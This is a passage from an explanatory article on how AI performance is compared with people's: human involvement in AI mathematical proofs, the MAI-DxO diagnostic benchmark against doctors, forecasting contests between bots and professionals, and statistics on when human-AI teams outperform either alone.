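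*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes six levels for science in general. At level 0, the AI only does calculations or searches that someone explicitly asks for. At level 3, it chooses and runs experiments within a question that people have defined. At level 4, it also comes up with subsidiary questions and hypotheses within a broad field, and at level 5 it identifies important problems and needs no human intervention in discovery. According to the paper, the levels describe human intervention and don't by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit.

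A level is hard to interpret without knowing which scale it comes from. At level 4, the highest in *The Agentic Researcher*, the human researcher still provides the idea and a plan with goals, constraints and a list of what has already failed, and later decides which results are worth publishing. That seems closer to level 3 on the six-level scale.

One project can also involve several degrees of autonomy. The developers of the model ZGCM-1 therefore rated each part of their research and development separately, with ratings from 2 to 4 out of 5. For running experiments, *ZGCM-1* (2026) defines level 2 as launching them from fixed templates, and level 4 as planning, running and troubleshooting a series of them within set goals and budgets. Separate ratings take more work than a single one, but they are much harder to misread.

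Google DeepMind's team for Aletheia, a mathematics research agent, suggests rating a result's autonomy and novelty separately. This makes sense because an AI can be fully autonomous on a problem that nobody had bothered to try. The autonomy rating is mainly human, collaborative or essentially autonomous, and the novelty rating ranges from negligible to landmark breakthrough. The team also proposes "human-AI interaction cards", which document the exchanges between people and the AI, and it has published its prompts and the model's outputs.

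An AI can solve a problem autonomously in an evaluation that also relies on human work. Aletheia worked through 700 problems listed as open in a database of the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures, and it autonomously solved four open questions. Its developers call the evaluation as a whole semi-autonomous because human experts had to judge the candidate solutions that survived automatic checking. The success rate was about 0.6%, which is useful to a team that has the capacity to check the candidates.

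### How First Proof recorded human involvement

The first round of First Proof, in February 2026, consisted of ten questions from the organisers' own unpublished research. The organisers counted an attempt as a success only if the AI produced the proof autonomously, without relying on people for any mathematical idea or for help in isolating the core of the problem. But they didn't supervise the runs, so human involvement is known only from what each participant chose to disclose.

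*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reported that Aletheia had solved six of the ten FirstProof problems, according to most of the experts consulted. The experts disagreed about one of the six. The prompts and raw outputs are public, so anyone can check them for hints.

OpenAI said its entry had limited human supervision. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts. These are at least three of the kinds of help listed in the table above. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this help, which doesn't make the proofs less valid. But its tally shouldn't be compared directly with Aletheia's, and it's hard to see how anyone could correct for the difference afterwards.

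### Who did what in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Some of the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that these points all lie on a single line. In 2026, Claude was involved in two results about the hypothesis, with very different amounts of human guidance.

In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had proved that at least 67.2% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function are on the critical line, up from 41.6%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the whole Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Sumner mostly offered encouragement, such as "keep going". Two of Anthropic's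 mathematicians then checked the paper, and another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version.

This result is close to autonomous. Nobody gave Claude a mathematical idea during the search, although it relied heavily on earlier papers by human mathematicians. Encouragement was still a kind of help, because Claude would have failed a test that stopped after the first 650 ideas.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the November proof of the full hypothesis as joint work with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement, which says that he started them on combining two different ideas from a simplified setting and then "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting". After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. Among other contributions, Claude proposed how long a particular chain of constructions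 in the argument had to be, which Alpöge expects will astonish other mathematicians.

Alpöge also says that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics later in the proof, and that his description of it paraphrases Claude's summary. He credits earlier work from OpenAI too. He recognised one argument in that work as a known method with an ingredient missing, and much of the project went into supplying it. The dated steps run from 6 October to 16 November.

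According to one participant's recollection and a timeline that Claude compiled, Alpöge chose the direction and recognised what was promising, and Claude did most of the technical work near the end, including some of the inventing. For the August result, Anthropic also published detailed transcripts, which are much better evidence of who did what.

The proof's correctness isn't in doubt. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the 17 million lines of code the day after the announcement. Several independent programs checked the proof, and others confirmed that it proves the right statement. Checks like these can't establish who had the ideas, which is a separate question.

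It is unclear whether Claude would have found the proof without Alpöge. In August it failed to prove the hypothesis with only encouragement, which suggests that his guidance mattered. But the model may have improved by November, and OpenAI's argument wasn't available in August. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* judged that the proof, unlike other recent AI-powered results, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises an earlier Quanta article that contrasted Alpöge's repeated, expert-guided work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. So for AI mathematics in general, it has become very hard to defend the sceptic's position that people make all the discoveries and use AI as a tool. For this proof, both that position and the claim that Claude did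 it alone are wrong.

The two results are easy to confuse. The summary line of The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) credits the solution to a high school dropout who typed three words into Claude. That person was Sumner, who did so in August, and the body of the article distinguishes between the two events.

A paper's byline is a poor guide to how much human guidance the AI received. Quanta notes that OpenAI signs its recent mathematical papers as a company, Anthropic has listed Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still lists people. Because these companies have different policies on credit, the same amount of guidance would produce a different byline at each. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June, asks authors to disclose their use of AI but reserves credit and responsibility for people. Hexagon, a new site for mathematics papers,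 goes further by requiring contributors to say how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand.

### Writing most of the code

Software companies often report the share of their code that AI writes. In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

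The two figures are compatible because one is the share of code that AI wrote and the other is the share of changes it made without help. Suppose a team makes 100 changes of 100 lines each. AI makes 12 of them alone, and in each of the other 88 it writes 90 lines and a person writes 10. AI has then written 91% of the code but made 12% of the changes without help. If the people had typed only instructions, AI would have written all of the code, and its share of unaided changes would still be 12%.

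The 88% figure is also limited because it puts every degree of help into one category. An engineer who spends ten seconds telling an agent to use a different file counts the same as one who spends a day redesigning its work. The figure could stay at 88% for years while engineers' effort fell by nine-tenths, or it could drop because engineers had stopped checking the work closely.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track measures that would help to tell these cases apart. They argue that benchmarks are a poor guide to how far AI has automated AI research. Most benchmarks test software engineering and leave out choosing which ideas to pursue, and an AI that scores highly may not make a real team more productive.

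| Measure | What it would add to the share of code |
|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | How much human work remains, and of what kind |
| Number of researchers, and the share of spending that goes on capital rather than labour | Whether computing is replacing people |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI has moved beyond routine work |
| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | Where people have given up the right to approve each step |
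| Reviews of how well past oversight worked | How many of the AI's mistakes people missed |

Chan and colleagues don't think any one of these metrics is sufficient. Headcount, for instance, could rise at a company that was automating quickly if it was also expanding. Combinations are more informative. It would be worrying if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while people found more defects in its work. They consider headcount and capital share fairly easy to track, researchers' time somewhat harder, and reviews of past oversight the hardest. Since some of the numbers are commercially sensitive, they suggest that governments set up confidential reporting.

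The time measure would probably help most with the 88% figure. Knowing that people contributed to 88% of the changes is much more useful alongside how many hours they spent on them.

### Separating the AI's work from the guide's

People who prefer unaided scores and people who prefer guided ones are both right about the cases they have in mind. The first group worries that a guided score can credit an AI with its guide's ideas. The second replies that hardly anyone uses these systems without steering them, so an unaided score can badly understate what a system does with a skilled user.

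Suppose a task has one hard step and four routine ones, and a model must get all five right to complete it. The model gets the hard step right 10% of the time and each routine step 95% of the time, so it completes 8% of such tasks unaided. If an expert supplies the hard step, it completes 81%. The model is therefore very valuable to an expert who can do the hard step in a minute, but it nearly always fails for a novice who can't.

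Giving the same hints to a weaker model can show how much they contributed. Suppose an older model gets the hard step right 1% of the time and each routine step right 90% of the time. It would complete under 1% of the tasks unaided and 66% with the hint. The newer model succeeds 12 times as often as the older one without the hint but only 1.2 times as often with it, so most of the newer model's 81% success rate with the hint comes from the expert.

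Evaluators can also keep the model the same and change the person guiding it, to see whether a result depends on one unusually good mathematician or whether most specialists could have got it. This is expensive, and it's impossible for a discovery like the Riemann proof, because every later guide would already know that a proof exists. The best evidence is then a complete record of the prompts, corrections and discarded attempts, which is easy to keep if someone decides to do so before the work starts.

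## Which people the AI is compared with, and what they may use

Whether AI does better than humans can also depend on how skilled the people in the comparison are and how much help they have. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by October 2025 language models had overtaken the median member of the public at putting probabilities on future events. But GPT-4.5's Brier score of 0.101 was worse than the 0.081 of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests.

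How an AI compares with people can also depend on how many people take part, whether the evaluator averages their scores or pools their answers, how the evaluator pays them, and what they may look up. Microsoft has compared one medical system with doctors under more than one of these arrangements.

### Diagnosis by chat

MAI-DxO is a scaffold that makes one language model act as a panel of five doctors, each with a job such as challenging the leading diagnosis or objecting to expensive tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The journal chooses these cases because they are difficult and instructive.

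The test-taker, either a doctor or an AI, reads two or three sentences about a patient, for example a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and failing lungs, then can ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only what the test-taker asks for. If the test-taker orders a test that the patient's own doctors never ran, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the test-taker was on the wrong track. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as potentially problematic, but none revealed the diagnosis.

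Another model, the judge, compared the final diagnosis with the journal's on a five-point scale. A 4 or 5 counted as correct, since the patient's care would be largely the same. The judge was OpenAI's o3, which also powered the main version of MAI-DxO, and this could have biased the marking. But doctors re-marked 112 of the diagnoses, half of them from human test-takers, and disagreed with the judge on only five. They thought four of those five marks were too strict.

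The benchmark also measures cost, so that nobody can do well just by ordering every test. A round of questions counts as one visit and costs $300, and the price of each test comes from a US health system's 2023 price list. The measure leaves out discomfort, delay and risk to the patient, as well as the cost of running the model, which was about 15 cents per case.

| | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
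|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors, on average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 with a simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), reported the 85.5% score and said that MAI-DxO was both more accurate and cheaper than doctors. That was true of the version with a budget, but the version that scored 85.5% cost 2.4 times as much per case as the doctors. The table also shows that o3 was already far more accurate than the doctors without the scaffold, and that the scaffold mainly saved money.

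### What references did to the ratio

The 21 doctors had a median of 12 years' experience; 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI did all 304. Using the full set didn't give the AI an advantage, since it tended to do better on those 56.

The doctors had to work without search engines, AI, textbooks or colleagues. Nori and colleagues explain that the journal's cases are online, so a doctor with a search engine could have found the answers. King and Nori also say that the ban allowed a fair comparison with "raw human performance". The first reason is good, though blocking particular sites, as Anthropic did for Humanity's Last Exam, might have been enough. The second is weaker, because a language model still benefits during the test from the great deal of medical writing it has learned from, whereas a doctor without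 books loses something they normally rely on.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a new version of the study in *Science* and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). This time, some of the generalists could use textbooks and internet search. Park (박, 2026) gives the results in the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), and they appear here beside those from 2025.

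| Cases and doctors | AI | Doctors | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: hard cases, no references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 | 66 points |
| 2026: hard cases, no references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 | 61 points |
| 2026: hard cases, with references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 | 47 points |
| 2026: emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 | 33 points |

News outlets could choose among these ratios. On the same day, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) described the system as more than twice as accurate as doctors, while the Indian news site ummid.com ran the headline *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate than doctors* (2026).

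If the doctors with and without references were otherwise alike, references raised their score by 14 points, or nearly two-thirds. That cut the ratio of the AI's score to the doctors' from 3.8 to 2.3 but closed less than a quarter of the gap in points. The AI still led generalists who had books and a search engine by 47 points, which is far too much for the ban on references to explain.

Ratios are a poor way to report such results because they depend heavily on how low the human score is. One extra percentage point for the doctors lowers the ratio by 0.16 when they score 22%, but by less than 0.04 when they score 47%. Even a perfect AI could be only 2.1 times as accurate as doctors who get 47% right. The fall from 2.3 on hard cases to 1.7 on emergency cases is therefore weak evidence about the AI, whose score hardly changed. The emergency cases are also closer to ordinary hospital work.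 None of the patients in the 304 journal cases were healthy or had a harmless condition, so that part of the test can't show how often the AI would diagnose a disease that a patient doesn't have.

An average also doesn't show how much doctors differ. The best of the 21 doctors in 2025 got 41% right, about twice the average. If all 21 had been equally good and had each done 36 cases (the average number), luck alone would probably have raised the top score to about a third. So some doctors were probably better than others, but even the best scored well below the AI.

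The instructions may also have lowered the doctors' scores. The doctors had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Payment can have a similar effect. People paid a fixed fee per case earn more per hour by working faster, whereas a bonus for correct diagnoses gives them a reason to slow down.

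### Specialists and teams

The main objection to the 2026 study is that it tested the wrong doctors. Park reports the technology site TechCrunch's point that specialists or teams handle cases this difficult in real hospitals. Critics had said much the same of the 2025 version, and Nori and colleagues themselves asked whether such systems should be compared with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams. Microsoft argues that no single doctor could cover the full range of the journal's cases, which is true, but hospitals refer patients for the same reason.

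*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* compared language models with 22 gastroenterologists on 67 difficult cases in their field. The suggestions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, covered 76.1% of the diagnoses that the researchers considered instructive, against 45.5% for the specialists, who could use search engines and other traditional resources. Specialists with references can therefore still score below a model. But the task was to suggest possible diagnoses, which is easier than committing to one, and the gastroenterologists didn't work as a hospital team.

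How well a team would do depends on how much its members' knowledge overlaps. Suppose four doctors with references each solve 36% of the hard cases, and their successes are independent. At least one of them would then have the right diagnosis in 1 − 0.64^4, or 83%, of cases, the same as MAI-DxO's score. If they all knew the same diseases, the team would still solve only 36%. The team would also have to recognise the right diagnosis when one member suggested it. Four generalists would probably score well below 83%, but a team with the right specialists might not.

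The AI's top score in 2025 also came from pooling. Several panels worked on each case independently, and another panel chose the final diagnosis. Microsoft therefore compared pooled AI answers with the average of individual doctors. Pooling made little difference here, because a single panel scored 81.9%.

It's fair to conclude that MAI-DxO is much better than a lone generalist at solving written versions of difficult cases. This matters most where patients have access only to a lone generalist, as in the remote and under-resourced clinics that Nori and colleagues mention. Doctors at a teaching hospital can't conclude much from it, because they can consult specialists. According to Park, Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Whether doctors do better when they use such a system is a separate question.

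### First in the Cup, level with the professionals

Two forecasting results from 2026 seem to conflict. AI systems took the top two places in the summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus that is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). But when Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, on questions from May to August, the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calculates that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points.

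Anyone can enter the Cup, whereas Metaculus's *FutureEval* compares bots with hand-picked professionals. Many Cup entrants also answer only a few questions, which can make a bot's rank look better than it is. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the rank of Metaculus's highlighted bot in three earlier Cups, using two different denominators.

| Cup | Rank | Among all entrants | Among those who answered over 75% of questions |
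|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th | Top 7% (of 551) | Top 73% (of 51) |
| Autumn 2025 | 23rd | Top 4% (of 539) | Top 55% (of 42) |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd | Top 3% (of 1,130) | Top 61% (of 54) |

From autumn to spring, the bot improved on the first measure but got worse on the second. The second is a better guide to skill, because a bot can beat hundreds of occasional visitors on the first just by answering every question.

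Luck also plays a large part in the Cup, which has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the spring comparison between professionals and bots, which had 99 questions, the top professional's average score had a margin of error of about 6.4 points, while fewer than 5 points separated the first professional from the ninth. With fifty questions, that margin of error would be about 9 points. On the leaderboard in de Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a person was still in second place on 20 August. The bots cassi and manticAI were fourth and fifth, though both had finished behind all ten professionals in the spring comparison. They may have improved since then, but they also faced different competitors.

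Pooling is the other part of the explanation. The two teams were almost level in the summer, but professionals took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, yet their team was only 1.25 points ahead.

This can happen if the bots' individual errors are larger but tend to cancel out when their forecasts are averaged. Suppose each forecaster's squared error has two parts, one shared by their whole group because everyone misreads the same news, and one independent of the other members. The shared part is 6 for both groups, and the individual part is 4 for a professional and 8 for a bot, so one professional has an error of 10 and one bot has an error of 14. Averaging ten forecasts divides the individual part by ten, which gives team errors of 6.4 and 6.8 and reduces the gap from 4 to 0.4.

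Those numbers are invented, and Metaculus takes the median instead of the average on yes-or-no questions. Its results still fit the pattern. In the spring, the best single bot trailed the professional team by 4.51 points, while the ten-bot team trailed by 1.25. But pooling helps only if the extra forecasters are good enough. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

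Even the finding that nine of the ten professionals beat every bot depends on the scoring. Metaculus ranked individuals by their total points, so skipping questions usually lowered a participant's rank. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th, but its average of 23.16 points per question was the fifth highest among the top twenty, behind only four professionals. Metaculus has a good reason to use totals, because a high average over a few questions may be luck, and the margin of error on Preseen-Chestnut's average was about 12 points.

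For a decision about replacing one professional with one bot, the relevant results are the individual rankings, which still favoured the best professionals in the summer. The team results are more relevant to an organisation that can afford ten of either. Despite the near-tie between the teams, either could be better, since the 95% interval in the spring ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots.

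A similar dispute concerns ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that the best models had probably caught up. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment is a forecasting firm with a stake in the answer, but it is right that such a baseline can't show how people would do on current questions with the tools they have now.

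A reader of *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that its baseline was too strong, because it compared one model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. Taking the median does remove many individual errors. But the same baseline can also be too weak if the forecasters worked alone, because they missed what they would have learned from each other.

### Standards for human baselines

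Kevin Wei and colleagues argued in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) that researchers often claim superhuman AI performance based on human scores that are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support the claim. They proposed a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines.

*HumanVQA* audited benchmark reports and found that they usually include little information about how people were tested. Of the 49 reports with a human baseline, 47 gave a numerical score, but only one stated the resolution of the screen on which people saw the images. Resolution matters because a person can't read small print in a blurred picture, and the resulting low score could look like evidence that the AI sees better.

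*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks researchers who use a human baseline to report how many people it included, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. Researchers also have to justify summarising the human scores with anything other than the mean or the measure they used for the model. They would therefore have to explain comparing a single model's average score with the score of a pooled crowd, but not comparing an AI's best attempt with the average person, because the human figure would be a mean. Where a human baseline isn't feasible or appropriate, researchers should explain why and offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

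A fully reported baseline can still be weak. Nori and colleagues stated who their doctors were, which cases the doctors saw and what they couldn't use, but the study still compared the AI with generalists who had no books. Because these conditions were reported, critics could identify the missing comparison, and the next version of the study included part of it.

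## Scoring a person and an AI together

Doctors who use a diagnostic AI normally look at its suggestion and then decide, so a patient's diagnosis depends on how well the doctor and the AI do together.

### Gain over the person and gain over the AI

Call the joint score on a task T, the person's score on the same task alone Y_H, and the AI's score alone Y_A. Khosravi and Huo define two gains:

gain over the human = E[T − Y_H]

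gain over the AI = E[T − Y_A]

Here E[...] means the average over tasks. Augmentation is a positive gain over the human alone, and synergy, which many papers call complementarity, is a positive gain over both the human alone and the AI alone. In the invented test of 100 scans (70 for doctors, 85 for the AI, 80 for doctors using it), the gain is 10 points over the doctors and −5 points over the AI.

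A gain just above zero may not be worth having, because pairing a doctor with the AI takes the doctor's time and the software costs money. Khosravi and Huo therefore let the evaluator set a minimum for each gain. If a hospital would pay for a doctor's check only if it added at least three points to the AI's score of 85, the joint score would need to be at least 88.

### Accepting good advice and overriding bad advice

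The solo scores of 70 and 85 don't show whether the doctor and the AI get the same scans wrong. Suppose the 100 scans divide up like this.

| Who would be right alone | Scans | Result when the doctor uses the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | Right |
| Only the AI | 25 | Right if the doctor accepts the AI's answer |
| Only the doctor | 10 | Right if the doctor overrides the AI |
| Neither | 5 | Wrong |

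Let a be the share of the 25 on which the doctor accepts the AI's correct answer, and b the share of the 10 on which the doctor overrides its error. Then

joint score = 60 + 25a + 10b

The doctor described earlier, who wrongly overruled the AI ten times and caught five of its mistakes, has a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, for a score of 60 + 15 + 5 = 80. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, the score is 60 + 20 + 6 = 86, just above the AI's. A doctor who always knew which of the two was right would score 95, the highest score possible from choosing between the two answers. Researchers call a "relative AI reliance" and b "relative self-reliance" (*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, 2024).

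The assisted doctor outscores the AI alone only if they correct more of its wrong answers than they reject right ones, or 10b > 25(1 − a). The AI's help raises the doctor's score only if it corrects more errors than it causes, or 25a > 10(1 − b). Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient for synergy, provided that the person never abandons an answer that they and the AI agree on.

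Changing how much the doctor trusts the AI can't produce synergy by itself. A doctor who sides with the AI in 80% of disagreements, with no idea which of them is right, has a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 and scores 82. Whatever the percentage, the score stays between 70 and 85. To score above 85, the doctor needs some ability to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

The ceiling depends on how much the doctor's and the AI's errors overlap. It would be 85, making synergy impossible, if the doctor were right only on scans that the AI also read correctly, and 100 if the doctor were right on all 15 scans that the AI misread. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examined this overlap on real forecasting benchmarks and found that current models don't naturally make errors that would allow a joint gain. Prompts designed to make a model's errors differ from people's had little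 effect.

Synergy can also disappear because the AI improves. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), it occurs only while an AI is good enough to help a person but not yet good enough to replace them, and overlap between what the two know narrows that range. The formula above gives a rough estimate of the range for a doctor who is right 70% of the time and whose errors are independent of the AI's. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, the pair does better than either alone if the AI's accuracy is between about 54% and 87%. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the range is only about 66% to 74%. A hospital could therefore lose synergy after upgrading its AI, even if its doctors used the new version exactly as they had used the old one.

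### The two rates in seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues collected seven studies in which clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. They published the counts for every combination of right and wrong answers, which makes it possible to calculate a and b for real clinicians.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
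| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Inflamed lesions, capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.81 | 0.90 |

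The last three studies showed synergy, where the clinicians alone were at least slightly better than the AI. In the other four, the AI was better than the clinicians, and the pair did worse than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which people may stop correcting an AI that is clearly stronger.

In the four studies without synergy, the counts suggest that clinicians relied on the AI too little. Clinicians who were right at first kept their answer at least 85% of the time when the AI was wrong. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in only 16% to 41% of cases. In the knee study, the radiologist, the AI or both were right in about 95% of cases, yet the joint score was 77%. The radiologists would have beaten the AI if they had accepted a third of its corrections instead of a sixth and had still caught as many of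 its errors.

The design of the studies may explain some of this reluctance. Giving an answer first can make a person slower to abandon it. Five of the seven studies also used simulated advice. The two that used a real AI tool, on colorectal lesions and spinal fractures, have by far the highest values of a. Two studies are too few to show that clinicians trust real tools more, but results from simulated AI may not carry over to hospitals.

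The results of the spinal study also depart from the formula. Clinicians reached the right answer in 10 of the 14 cases where they and the AI had both been wrong, and abandoned the right answer in 16 of the 177 cases where both had been right. The formula is therefore only an approximation when people reconsider a case.

### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis is the best-known evidence on whether such results are typical. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, it expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people working with AI scored worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23), but better than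 people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means that the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people without it.

The averages conceal large differences.

| Experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis | Joint score against the better party (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
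| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero, though it differs significantly from the loss on decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a creative task has routine parts that a person can leave to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

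Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative strength with an experiment that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks. On identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI again scored 73%, and together they scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, and the results fit this. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, people settled about 86% of their disagreements with the AI correctly on birds but only 60% on reviews, where always siding with the AI would have been correct in 69% of disagreements.

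A preference for one's own answer could produce the same pattern without any difference in judgement. Suppose a doctor accepts 60% of the AI's useful corrections (a) and overrides 80% of its correctable errors (b). On the invented scans, where the AI is stronger, the joint score is 60 + 15 + 8 = 83, two points below the AI's. If the solo scores were swapped, with the doctor at 85 and the AI at 70, the same habits would give 60 + 6 + 20 = 86, one point above the doctor's. In six of the seven clinical studies, b was higher than a, so this preference is probably part of the explanation.

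The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis came out between January 2020 and June 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI systems, points out that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. Readers could reasonably have hoped that the loss was disappearing.

More recent evidence doesn't support that hope. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a system in which AI agents find new experiments, extract the numbers and update the averages on a schedule. It covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and hardly any of its studies were in the earlier analysis.

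| | 2024 meta-analysis | AutoAnalysis, 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Gain over the human alone (g) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Joint score against the better party (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The intervals for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap, so the table doesn't show that collaboration has got worse. Removing eight outlying experiments shrinks the newer figure from −0.35 to −0.20. That figure also depends on the 9% of results from experiments that tested the AI alone. Because the system accepts only peer-reviewed papers, its evidence lags behind the newest models.

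*AutoAnalysis* also found that people and AI did better together when they divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks. If a doctor read only the scans that doctors read best and the AI handled the rest, the doctor couldn't wrongly reject the AI's answers. But the comparison doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, because the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways. The 2024 meta-analysis had only three experiments with a fixed division of labour, too few to establish whether it helps.

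### Learning when to trust the AI

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn where the AI was weak. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) reanalyzes the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 tasks, with no practice, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition.

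| Conditions | Joint score against the better party (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explained its answers, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explained its answers, feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The most interesting difference is between the last two rows. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, which lowers b, unless the person has learned from feedback which explanations to doubt. A radiologist who finds out that the software keeps missing one kind of fracture can override it on those cases and accept its advice elsewhere, which raises both rates.

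The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The last row rests on 24 results and its interval includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the ones that provided it may have used easier tasks or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues say that only experiments that vary the feedback can settle the question. But most of the studies reported only an average over all trials, including the early ones before anyone had learned much, so it could understate what practised users can do.

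Feedback is also harder to get outside a laboratory. A radiologist may never hear how a patient's case turned out, or may hear months later, when they no longer remember what the software advised.

### Rare errors and average scores

An average score can fail to reflect the reason for having a person check the AI. An anonymous referee of an early version of the 2024 meta-analysis argued, in comments published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that people insist on human involvement in high-stakes decisions, even where the AI does better on average, because they fear rare, serious errors. In software, an error rate of 1% or even 0.1% can be crippling.

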